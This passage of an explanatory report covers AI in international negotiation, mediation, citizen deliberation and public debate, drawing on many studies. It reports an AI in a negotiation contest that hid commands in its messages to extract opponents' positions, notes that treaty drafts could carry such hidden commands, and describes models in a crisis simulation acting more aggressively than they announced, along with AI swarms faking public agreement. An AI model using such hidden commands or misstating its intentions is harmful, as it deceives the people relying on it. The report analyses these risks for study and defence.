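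Waiting until the price is settled is meant to make honesty safer. Before then, a buyer with an urgent product launch has reason to hide the deadline, because the seller could hold out for more money. Afterwards, the seller can't use the deadline to raise the price unless the buyer agrees. The buyer can then ask for a quick transfer, and may discover that the seller wants one too.

In 65 of the 75 pairs, both people accepted the replacement deal. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. The price stayed the same in 73 proposals and fell in the other two. The model mostly added terms about when to pay, how to transfer the domain and who would cover the fees. Only 12 of the original deals had included any terms besides the price.

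People who used the intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for a control group that kept its original deals. They also thought their deals were fairer.

Earlier software for improving finished deals was much less successful. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. Those pairs had to reopen the negotiation themselves, whereas GPT-4.1 wrote the new deal and the parties only had to accept or reject it.

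The experiment doesn't show how much value the model created. Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction rather than what the deals were worth, and they acknowledge that people may have been happier partly because they were interviewed about their interests, which the control group was not. The deals were also easy to accept, since the price rarely changed and many of the new terms were ordinary details a lawyer would have added.

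Confiding in the model may be less safe for people who will bargain with each other again. If the replacement deal includes a very fast transfer, the seller can guess that the buyer was in a hurry and hold out for more next time. This would matter to companies with regular suppliers and to governments that negotiate with the same neighbours for decades.

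## Could persuasive AI be used in international negotiations?

At least one government envoy already uses AI to prepare for international negotiations, and AI could plausibly help countries draft agreements and find concessions to trade. There is much less reason to expect it to persuade another government to change its position. No published experiment has shown AI persuading real diplomats, and states have reasons to hold firm that people in persuasion studies don't.

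AI could prepare a country's negotiators, draft texts and look for trades, persuade the other country's delegation, persuade that country's public and legislature, or mediate between the two sides. The evidence differs a great deal between these five uses.

### Why states are hard to talk round

A diplomat acts on instructions from her ministry, so she can't change her position as easily as a participant in the British contest with human experts, who only had to move a slider. If an AI convinced her during talks over fishing rights that her country was asking for too much, she would still have to convince her superiors before she could offer anything new. She might succeed, because diplomats report home and recommend changes. But her ministers would hear the argument second-hand, without the AI there to answer their objections.

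Governments also decide in groups, which may be harder to persuade than individuals. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites a 2024 foreign-policy experiment by Wayne and colleagues, in which groups initially thought an adversary was more determined than individuals did, and revised that judgement less when they received new information.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why even two well-informed governments can fail to reach a deal that would suit both. Suppose two states claim a territory worth 100 to each of them. The stronger state has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the stronger state and 40 − 10 = 30 to the weaker one. Any split that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

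One obstacle is that each state knows things about its army and its resolve that the other doesn't. If the stronger state says its chance of winning is really 80%, it can demand at least 70. The claim might be true, but a bluffing state would say the same thing, so the weaker state should discount it however well an AI has written it. States make such claims believable by taking actions, such as moving troops, that a bluffer would be less willing to take.

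States also can't always bind themselves to an agreement. Suppose both sides know that the stronger state's chance of winning a war will rise to 80% next year. The stronger state could then demand at least 70, whatever it had signed this year, leaving the weaker state at most 30. Fighting now is also worth 30 to the weaker state, so it may prefer to fight before the balance shifts. A more eloquent promise wouldn't help, because the weaker state fears what its rival will want to do later.

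Persuasion can achieve more when a government has misunderstood something, such as what a proposal would cost or why the other side wants it.

### Preparing negotiators

An AI could summarise years of meetings before a negotiation, predict the other side's objections and play its delegate in a rehearsal. *TRADEVERSE* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) tested parts of this work on records from the World Trade Organization, where members challenge each other's trade rules in committee. It covers 1,170 of these disputes, dating from 1995 to 2026. In one, China complained about Türkiye's extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Türkiye at first said only that officials were discussing the matter, but six months later it defended the tariffs as protection for a young industry.

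Six models read the minutes with every country's name hidden and tried to identify the country answering the complaint. They were right between 81% and 93% of the time. However, the minutes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

The models also wrote their own versions of the country's last statement in each dispute. These were fluent and suitably diplomatic but shared little specific content with the real ones. That isn't always a failure, since a government could reasonably have said several different things. Five of the six models came closer to the real statement when they could read the whole history of the dispute instead of only the last meeting. On this evidence, a model could help a negotiator learn about an old dispute but couldn't reliably predict the exact argument she will face. The models never bargained with anyone, so the test can't show whether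 preparing with one would get a negotiator a better deal.

In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, a senior negotiator and Vladimir Putin's envoy for economic cooperation with other countries, said that AI helps him prepare for negotiations. According to *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ, he said that one can ask a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. He added that people must always check the results.

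24 Канал's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same remarks, connects them to the talks on ending the war in Ukraine. But both outlets quote Dmitriev only on agreements in general, so we don't know whether he used AI in those talks. We also have only his own account of how useful it was.

Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* reports that staff across the US State Department use an internal chatbot called StateChat, and that the department has trained about 55,000 people in generative AI. So some staff probably use it to prepare for negotiations, but the report doesn't mention this. The AI Negotiation Forum may provide better information. It surveyed negotiators, mediators and diplomats in October and November 2026 and plans to discuss the findings in January 2027.

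### Drafting agreements and finding trades

During the talks, AI could compare drafts, point out conflicting clauses and suggest packages in which each country concedes on the issues that matter less to it. When pairs of GPT-5 models negotiated a job offer, they found almost all of the available joint value. But international agreements usually involve more issues and parties, and the parties have stronger reasons to hide their priorities.

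An agreement that looks good on paper can also turn out badly. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates negotiations in which AI models represent six countries and bargain over tariffs and shares of each other's imports. Software checks whether the agreed terms are possible, limits deliveries to what exporters can produce, and calculates the effects over five years. A final index combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and the supply of critical goods.

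Models that reasoned step by step before acting reached agreement 75% of the time, but their countries scored only 57.1 on this index. A system that also reviewed how its past deals had turned out scored 68.8. In a separate test, that system's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 repetitions of the simulation. A trade ministry can't practise like this on real treaties, because their results may take years to appear and depend on many other things. It could practise in a simulation, but only if the simulated economy resembled the real one. Kong and colleagues designed their simulation to compare AI systems, not to predict what real policies would do.

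The simulation also includes a deal's effects on countries outside it. Suppose a country buys 20% of its cobalt from one supplier, 50% from another and 30% from a third. It then promises to buy 30% from the first supplier in return for lower tariffs. Under the simulation's rules, the other two share the remaining 70% in their old proportions, so their shares fall to 43.75% and 26.25%. Both parties to the deal may be better off while the other two suppliers lose sales. An AI that searches only for trades that benefit the negotiating countries would count this as a success.

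Dmitriev's example includes drafting, but no public record shows that wording from an AI has ended up in a signed international agreement. He also described using AI to make a text more favourable to Russia, rather than to look for terms that would benefit both sides.

### Persuading the other delegation

In international negotiations, AI could write a delegation's messages, advise a diplomat during a meeting, or talk directly with the other side. No government or international body has publicly reported using AI to change another delegation's position. In the experiments most similar to this use, AI systems played against each other.

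In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions that involved nuclear weapons or threats to use them. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to surrender, but they never picked one in roughly 650 choices. Their most accommodating choice was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times.

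Overall, the models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude's minor actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its most serious ones were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust to it.

GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when a crisis had a deadline. In open-ended crises, it was restrained and lost all four it played against other models. In crises with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have contributed.

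These games were far from real diplomacy because the models were competing for territory and status, every game ended with a winner, and nobody was trying to agree on the text of a treaty. The games also had no human players for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but those models were older. The simulated crises in Payne's games are better evidence about how a model might advise a leader than about whether it could persuade a leader.

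Friendly messages seem to have worked better in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026). Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody, which describes much of what diplomats say to each other. Four small models played simple two-player games for ten rounds, choosing between two actions in each round. In half of the games, they exchanged a one-sentence message before every choice. They switched from their previous action 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Their average payoffs were also higher with messages.

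Much of this effect comes from how two of the models, Qwen and Granite, behaved without messages. They switched actions more than 90% of the time, even in a game where one action was better whatever the other player did. Messages largely stopped the switching. In the other two models, messages reduced switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

The experiment measured whether a model stuck to an action, not whether it persuaded its partner. Both players also saw all the payoffs, so neither could gain by exaggerating how much it wanted something. Fearon's problem arises when states have private information about how much they want something. Economists' theories predict that cheap talk will be informative when interests are sufficiently aligned, so it should help least in the hardest disputes.

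Tests closer to real diplomacy are scarce. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records of research published between 2018 and April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization as stand-ins. The other five concerned military decisions, war games, the risk of escalation, territorial disputes, and the balance between national interests and ethics, rather than the persuasion of another country's negotiators.

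A search of abstracts can miss relevant work, and Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments may have run secret tests. They propose testing AI on narrow tasks, such as finding ambiguous clauses in a draft, and comparing officials who use it with a ministry's existing practice. Researchers could study persuasion similarly by recruiting retired diplomats for simulated talks, giving them binding instructions and randomly deciding which teams get an AI adviser. The results would still not show how a government behaves when its own interests are at stake, but they would come much closer to showing it than any evidence available now.

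### Persuading the public behind the delegation

International agreements often need approval at home. *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, describes negotiation between states as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and, at the same time, with the legislatures, parties and interest groups in their own countries. Putnam called the set of deals a country would approve its "win-set". Two countries can ratify an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

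Suppose an island and its mainland neighbour are dividing a shared catch of fish. The island's parliament will ratify a deal if at least half of the public supports it. If the island gets 50% of the fish, 40% of the public supports the deal, and each extra percentage point of the catch adds one percentage point of support. The island therefore needs at least 60% of the fish. The mainland's parliament will let the island have up to 65%.

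| Change in support among islanders | Smallest share the island would ratify | Deals both parliaments would ratify |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% to 65% |
| Up 8 points | 52% | 52% to 65% |
| Down 8 points | 68% | None |

A campaign that makes islanders more favourable to an agreement enlarges the set of possible deals, but it also weakens the island's negotiators. Before the campaign, they could truthfully say that their parliament would reject any deal that gave the island less than 60%. Afterwards, the mainland can hold out for a deal that gives the island only 52%. The mainland therefore has a reason to win over the island's public, while the island's delegates may prefer the public to be reluctant. A third country that wants the talks to fail could try to turn islanders against any deal.

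Chatbots have produced shifts larger than 8 points right after a conversation, but in this case they would have to shift opinion across a whole country, and the shift would have to last until the vote. A texting campaign with the response rates seen in the US midterms would shift average opinion by about 0.03 points. If a point on a rating scale equals a point of public support, the island's minimum would fall from 60% to 59.97%. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion by a chatbot that everyone used would shift opinion by about 1.2 points and lower the minimum to 58.8%. Neither change would matter much unless the win-sets already nearly overlapped.

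A legislature is a much smaller audience than the public. In the US Senate, 34 of the 100 members can block a treaty, so a persuader might need to change only a few votes. But advisers, party leaders and donors also try to influence senators. Nobody has tested whether AI can change how a legislator votes on a treaty.

The covert influence campaigns in OpenAI's first report had small audiences, and no public evidence connects any such campaign to the outcome of a ratification vote. A government could also use AI openly, for example by offering its citizens a chatbot that answers questions about a treaty. Other countries would probably object less to this than to a covert campaign, although the government would still choose the chatbot's instructions.

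### Mediating between states

An AI mediator could question each delegation in private and propose terms, as the go-between did in the sale of a web domain. But that go-between stepped in only after the two people had agreed on a deal. A government that is still negotiating has more reason to mislead a mediator and may also worry about who can read its answers.

Governments could likewise settle the main terms before they bring in the AI. An international organisation could run the model on its own computers and let both governments inspect the model's instructions. This would make it harder for one side to rig the mediation, but each government would still have to trust the organisation with its secrets.

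Besides proposing terms, a powerful government acting as mediator can offer aid, send peacekeepers or promise to punish whichever side breaks the agreement. These measures help with the commitment problem by changing what each side will want to do later. An AI could suggest such measures and might help monitor whether both sides comply, but some state or organisation would have to carry them out.

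No government or international body has publicly reported letting AI mediate between states, but there are early signs of interest among human mediators. *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026), a newsletter from the Open Knowledge Foundation, announces a course on AI for people who mediate conflicts.

### Would it help small countries?

A large country can send dozens of lawyers, economists and translators to trade talks, while a small one may have three people to cover several meetings at once. An AI that reads each new draft overnight and marks the changes would help the small delegation more, because the large one already has staff for that. It could also help a small country find an exchange of concessions that its officials don't have time to look for.

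Rich countries could gain the most if they use stronger models or give them better intelligence about the other side. In Anthropic's office marketplace, people with the weaker model got worse prices and hardly noticed. An international organisation could offer every delegation the same system, but some delegations would still have better intelligence about the other side and more people to check the AI's output.

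A model may also have more information about some countries than others. In the trade disputes, with all names hidden, the six models identified Western countries (a group that included Japan) 6.5 to 16.7 percentage points more often than others. When Banerjee and Dasgupta left out the European Union, which appears in many of the disputes, the gap was still 5.3 to 12.1 points. They suggest that the models may have been trained on more text about Western countries, but they didn't test this.

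These results don't show that the advice would be biased, because a model can recognise a country without favouring it. They do suggest that a delegation from outside the West should check how accurately a model describes the delegation's past positions. Giving the model the full record of a dispute would probably help, as it did for the written statements. A delegation could also put the same question to models from different countries and look at where their answers differ.

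### Leaks, escalation and borrowed words

An envoy who asks a chatbot to improve a draft may reveal his country's position, or even the worst deal his government would accept, to the company that runs the chatbot. АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), a Russian news report, says it is unclear whether Dmitriev meant a Russian model, because he had recently described talking about Russia with Grok, which belongs to the American company xAI. Nothing suggests that Dmitriev gave Grok anything confidential, but his example shows how easily an official could.

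Governments can reduce this risk by running an open model on their own computers, but that doesn't protect them from every weakness in the model. In the MIT negotiation contest, one AI got its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions by hiding commands in its messages. A delegation could hide similar commands in a draft treaty that it expects the other side's AI to read. Pozniak and Sania also warn that allies who use the same supplier may all make the same mistake. If two rival ministries use the same model, each could ask it what advice it would give the other. Officials can guard against some of this by removing hidden text from documents and keeping their own instructions from the model that reads outside drafts.

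Bad advice could be more dangerous than a leak. A ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises might have concluded that it was too cautious, and then received very different advice as a deadline approached. Real negotiations often have deadlines, so ministries should test models with and without them. Having a human make the final decision protects against bad advice when officials have time to question it, but in a crisis they may not. Human leaders also escalate, though, and Payne's games had no human players, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

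AI could also make it harder to know whose words a diplomat is hearing. Delegates look for meaning in small changes of wording, such as "must" becoming "should". If an AI model chose the new word, the change may mean nothing, or the government may not have noticed it. A warm personal message is weaker evidence of the sender's attitude if it took no effort to write.

Even before AI, diplomats could not always tell whose views a statement expressed, because ministries write speeches by committee and envoys read out statements they may not believe. When AI helps write the statements, diplomats can still meet in person and ask whether the other government has approved a particular sentence. If they doubt that an offer is serious, they can ask for a signed text or a first step that requires some sacrifice, as they would if a person had written every word.

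## Can AI help citizens deliberate?

AI can help small groups of citizens find a statement that most of them accept. People who research political issues with a chatbot learn about as much as people who use a search engine. There is much less evidence that AI helps citizens understand one another. In one experiment, AI facilitators shifted what groups decided without being instructed to.

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh reasons and evidence before reaching a collective decision. It should expose people to reasons they hadn't considered, give everyone an equal voice and leave them better informed. It should also produce decisions that the losing side can accept. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites evidence that people are more willing to accept an outcome they dislike if they think the process was fair and inclusive.

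These aims are hard to achieve for a whole country at once. In a referendum every vote counts equally, but nobody has to discuss anything. An online forum is open to everyone, but the most persistent users can dominate it. A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen residents to hear evidence, talk and make recommendations, but usually has room for only 50 to 200. The political scientist James Fishkin calls this a "trilemma" between participation, equality and deliberation. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could ease it.

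### Persuading people or helping them talk

Suppose a council asks residents whether to close a street to cars. A persuader working for the closure succeeds if more residents support it afterwards. The persuader may give accurate and useful reasons, but has no incentive to mention the best argument against the plan or to encourage a shopkeeper who opposes it to speak. A facilitator succeeds if the shopkeeper is heard and everyone understands the main arguments, whichever way they vote.

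Persuaders can contribute to deliberation, as opposing lawyers do in court. But someone has to make sure both sides get a fair hearing, and a persuader with a fixed goal is a poor choice for that job.

An early experiment showed that AI can improve a political conversation without changing anyone's policy positions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to reword messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views.

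### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. The participants never talked to each other directly. For each question, the process went as follows:

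1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements based on these opinions.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, given what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce several winning drafts.
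5. Participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
6. Each participant privately writes a criticism of that statement.
7. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and participants rank those too.

This system's reward model predicts how much each person will agree with a statement, whereas the one in the British persuasion experiments predicted how far a reply would move someone toward a chosen position. The system is therefore not designed to promote a side, though it is designed to seek agreement.

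The voting rule favours compromises. Suppose the system predicts these rankings of three drafts on the voting age:

| Participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Lower it to 16 | Try 16 in local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| Two people | Keep it at 18 | Try 16 in local elections | Lower it to 16 |
| One person | Try 16 in local elections | Lower it to 16 | Keep it at 18 |

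The local trial has the fewest first choices, but three of the five people prefer it to lowering the age everywhere, and three prefer it to keeping the age at 18. The rule, known as the Schulze method, picks the draft that wins every head-to-head comparison, if there is one. It also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

### Agreement and minority views

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each as a mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

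The human mediators weren't professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine would do better than an experienced mediator. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average, compared with 105 for the humans'), though participants still endorsed them more after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

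In three larger trials with 1,692 people, groups became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the majority's share of the group minus the minority's, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person in every five groups joining the majority. In the first of these trials, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

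In another trial, 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, and agreement did not rise. This suggests that mediation did more than expose people to other views. But it may not matter much whether the mediator is an AI, because views also converged in the rounds where groups preferred the human mediator's statement.

On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group. According to an analysis of the texts, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the criticisms helped dissenters. Participants' own views still moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

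Tessler and colleagues then repeated the process with 200 people representative of the UK population, in three one-hour sessions, and agreement rose again. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country increased from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused such shifts, although their test could have missed a small effect. Unlike a full citizens' assembly, the sessions had no expert witnesses. The system doesn't check facts, so if a whole group believes a false claim, the group's statement may repeat it.

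### Facilitating live discussions

Most meetings are live discussions, where a facilitator has to respond as people talk, and results in this setting have been less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to discuss for five minutes how to divide donations between charities. In the larger of two experiments, 675 people tried two kinds of AI facilitator and also held a discussion without one. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely without help.

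Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But messages were no more evenly divided among group members than before, and people wrote 14 messages per discussion, down from 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". Feeling heard may help the losing side accept a decision, but a council that relied only on satisfaction surveys would wrongly conclude that quiet residents had begun to speak more.

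AI facilitators may do better if they say less. In a live test described in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), some participants complained that an AI facilitator had followed up with only one or two people. A second version, which had learned when to step in, wrote 29% fewer words and drew slightly fewer complaints. Participants rated their groups as about equally productive with both versions.

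AI can also add arguments that a group has missed. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* describes two experiments in which 4,397 people in total discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes. A bot contributed missing arguments after two, five and eight minutes, which broadened the discussion even when the bot was labelled as an AI. This serves the aim of exposing people to reasons, but it also gives the bot's designers some influence over which reasons people hear.

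Some public consultations already use such tools. A Stanford University platform ran the video discussions in deliberative polls on drug-resistant infections in six middle-income countries. According to *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, the platform managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members to talk and intervened when people were rude. Human moderators ran the sessions with experts.

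In Britain, the think tank Demos is leading a €1 million trial called Waves with the councils of Camden and South Staffordshire. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that more than 1,200 Camden residents took part in the first phase, on adult social care. The trial is meant to test whether AI can bring many more people into local decisions, and the number of participants is only part of the answer.

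### Learning about the issues

People also need accurate information to deliberate well. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults taken just after the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research political issues before the vote.

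The researchers then asked 1,147 people to look into two of four subjects (immigration, climate change, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by nearly the same amount. The margin of error for this comparison was wider than the range the researchers had defined in advance as negligible, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the search engine users.

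In another experiment with 1,711 people, chatbots told to flatter or persuade users had about the same effect on knowledge as an ordinary chatbot. Two things might explain the apparent conflict with the large effects in the persuasion experiments. The persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects on the people it misled and the people it corrected may have cancelled out in the average. Participants also had a research task, so they may have read one-sided answers more critically than people who are just chatting.

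*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* compared GPT-4o with Google News in an experiment. People who used GPT-4o thought they had learned more than those who used Google News, but they were worse at recognising misinformation. The material GPT-4o found was also less relevant and more controversial. Chatbots may therefore be more useful for established issues than for the latest news, though newer models with better search tools could do better at both.

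### Is it enough to agree on a text?

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that high approval of a model's statement might mean that participants had understood each other's perspectives, or only that the model had found wording they could accept. Two neighbours could both approve a statement about the voting age without learning why the other disagreed, and in the Habermas Machine experiments they would never have met.

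Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. A system that rewards agreement may smooth over a conflict that people ought to have.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse one because it describes their differences fairly. In 30% of discussions, participants also said they had moved closer to the group's opinion. This is evidence that the process did more than produce clever wording, but it doesn't show that participants understood the people who disagreed with them. Researchers could test this by asking participants to explain the other side's reasons and letting members of that side judge the explanations.

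Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A party that needs a manifesto its members will support may be satisfied with an acceptable text, but a town recovering from a bitter dispute probably needs its residents to talk to each other. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that citizens' assemblies also give people practice in listening, reasoning and handling conflict. They would use AI for tasks such as translation and writing first drafts that the group revises together, but warn against tools that do the group's thinking for it.

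This disagreement will grow as the systems grow. A model can read a thousand opinions in seconds, but each participant still has to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Participants would save almost all of their time but get very little practice at deliberating.

### Do summaries leave out dissent?

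The Habermas Machine gave minorities slightly more than their share of influence, but only in groups of up to five. Summaries of larger consultations have been less fair. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 18 models summarised 3,000 opinions on ten questions and tended to under-represent minority views. Asking another general-purpose model to check a summary may not solve this, because such models' ratings correlated only weakly with people's (below 0.4).

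*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that most models covered people who spoke early or late in a debate more faithfully than those who spoke in the middle. A change to the prompt made no significant difference, but summarising in stages reduced the problem.

Tessler and colleagues suggest a similar approach for large groups in their 2026 paper. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the system would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which they couldn't do if a model turned a thousand opinions into one text in a single step.

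But working in stages could also filter out a minority's views. If 100 of the thousand residents share an objection and sit at random, each table will have about one of them. If a table drops that person's point, the point won't reach later stages from that table. Even if each of the three stages kept 80% of the objection's proper weight, only about half would remain at the end (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Letting people criticise each statement should help, as it did in the small groups. Organisers could also carry a list of unresolved objections from stage to stage, so that a point doesn't disappear just because few people at each table raised it.

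### Who sets up the facilitator?

Whoever runs an AI facilitator chooses the question, the participants, the model and the rule for combining opinions. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy that such choices built into the Habermas Machine. Suppose five residents rate two plans for a park from 0 to 10:

| Plan | Ratings | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
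| Playground | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Garden | 6, 6, 6, 6, 5 | 5.8 | 5 |

A system picks the playground if it maximises residents' average satisfaction and the garden if it protects the least satisfied resident. Both rules are defensible, so an organiser who had seen the opinions could choose whichever rule gave the result they wanted. Organisers can prevent this by fixing and publishing the rule before anyone writes an opinion.

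Influence that nobody intended is harder to guard against. In the charity experiment, groups with an AI facilitator gave up to 5.5 percentage points less of their budget to the Global Fund for Women than groups without one. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more important by repeating them. The analysis was exploratory, so the size of the shift needs confirming. If a council divided £1 million in this way, a 5.5-point shift would move £55,000.

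People may not be on guard against a biased AI facilitator. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes experiments in which participants were more open to opposing arguments when they thought an AI had written them, partly because they assumed an AI wouldn't be trying to persuade them. This openness could help a fair facilitator get people to consider the other side, but it would equally help a persuader posing as one.

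Human chairs also influence meetings, by choosing who speaks and how to sum up. But a biased chair affects one meeting at a time, while the same AI facilitator could tilt thousands in the same direction, especially if a few companies supply most of the models. However, organisers can examine an AI in ways they can't examine a chair. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the rankings that the reward model predicts for them, so that they can correct mistakes. A council could also give some groups a different facilitator, or none, and check whether they reach different decisions.

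## How could persuasive AI degrade public debate?

Persuasive AI could damage public debate even if it changed no election results. It could cause epistemic degradation, a decline in the public's ability to form accurate beliefs and to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. People might also misjudge how many others share a view. Researchers have found many errors in chatbots' political answers, and experiments show that AI can create an impression of public agreement and shift people's wording towards its own. There is little evidence so far that any of this has made the public as a whole worse informed.

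Persuasion can leave the public better informed, as when accurate figures convince people to support a tax on flights. Public debate can also degrade without a change in opinion, for example if two campaigns flood the same voters with false claims and leave them knowing less.

### More claims than anyone can check

Producing a claim now takes almost no effort, but checking one still takes time. The AI in the 2026 contest made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. If each took five minutes to check, a participant would need about three more hours to check them all. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to work out what matters most.

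Synthetic text, images and video are now common on most social media sites, according to the Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026). A Russian propaganda site has also used AI to publish more articles on more topics, according to a study described by PsyPost. In the study, readers found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones and the site just as credible.

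However, more articles don't necessarily mean more readers. *Misinformation reloaded?*, a commentary from the early years of generative AI, argues that fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI misinformation are overblown. Someone who reads ten articles a week will probably still read ten if the number available grows a thousandfold. The extra articles harm her only if search engines, social media feeds or friends put them among the ten she reads.

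AI can also make claims easier to check, because readers could use software like the automated fact-checker that Hackenburg and colleagues ran on the conversations in their study. The volume of text is growing, but the idea that this will make people less able to judge what they read is still a prediction.

### Faking public agreement

AI accounts could make people think that everyone else already agrees, rather than argue with them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts often posted the same text repeatedly, which made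 them easier to detect. In a swarm, one account could pose as a worried nurse and another as a retired lorry driver, and each could answer replies in character.

Fake agreement persuades people because real agreement is good evidence. Suppose a woman thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false. She then sees ten strangers repeat it, each of whom is 1.5 times as likely to do so if it is true than if it is false. If they judged independently, the odds that it is true are about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰), and she should be 98% sure. If one operator wrote all ten posts, they are no stronger evidence than a single post, and she should be at most 60% sure.

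Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea on 1,200 people in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They took messages from two real campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen and one claiming that elites had exploited COVID-19 for profit and power. Some participants saw identical copies of a message, some saw versions that ChatGPT had paraphrased, and a control group saw other posts.

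People who saw the paraphrased posts gave higher estimates than the control group of how much of the public accepted the campaign's story. The identical copies had no clear effect on these estimates, though the difference between the two kinds of post was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither kind clearly made people believe the story themselves. The identical copies made people less willing to share the posts, an effect that paraphrasing seemed to avoid. Software for detecting AI-written text mostly failed to recognise the paraphrases.

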